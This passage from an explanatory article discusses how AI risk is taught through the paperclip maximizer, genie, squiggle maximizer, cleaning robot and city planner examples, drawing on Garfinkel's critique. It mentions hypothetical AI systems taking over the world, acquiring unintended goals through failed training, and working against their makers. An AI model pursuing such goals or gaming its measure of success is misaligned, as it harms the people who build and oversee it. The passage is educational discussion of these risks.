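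Using "paperclips" this broadly also causes a practical problem. "The AI will make paperclips" was once a statement about what a machine would do. In the broad sense, it is a judgement about how valuable the result would be, so two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it counts as paperclips.

### Teaching with the stories

The paperclip story is worth teaching mainly because it shows, in a few sentences, that a machine can be very capable without having good intentions. Many newcomers assume that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. Garfinkel, who criticises much of the classic case for AI risk, rejects that assumption and uses the orthogonality thesis to explain why.

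He was still uneasy about deliberately silly thought experiments, even when the arguments around them convinced him. He says many machine learning researchers quickly lose patience with them. People who worry about pandemics or climate change can describe in some detail how things might go wrong, and a listener may reasonably be suspicious when the best-known illustration of a danger is something nobody expects to happen. He also complains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spends about ten pages on English commands with terrible literal interpretations but, as he remembers it, only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers were using to build advanced systems. But he thinks critics who publicly dismiss the arguments have some obligation to study them first.

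Another drawback of teaching with the genie story is that its usual moral is to word wishes carefully. That is decent advice for someone using an AI agent, but it suggests that a disaster would be the user's fault and that better wording would have prevented it.

Several replacements for the stories are available. The new name "squiggle maximizer" stops people asking who wanted the paperclips, but it means nothing to anyone who hasn't heard the explanation. The cleaning robot example shows how a measure of success goes wrong, and the city planner example shows why people might not notice. A writer on LessWrong has proposed that introductions to AI risk explain failed training alongside the older arguments, because it is a specific reason a machine might end up with a goal nobody intended.

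Garfinkel also describes a simpler way to begin, without a thought experiment. AI systems already do things their makers didn't intend, such as crashing cars or treating some groups unfairly in parole decisions. As people give these systems more power and responsibility, similar failures could do much more damage. This argument is easy to believe and to check against the news, but it doesn't explain why a machine might work skilfully against its makers. A teacher who wants to explain that will probably still need something like the paperclip maximizer.
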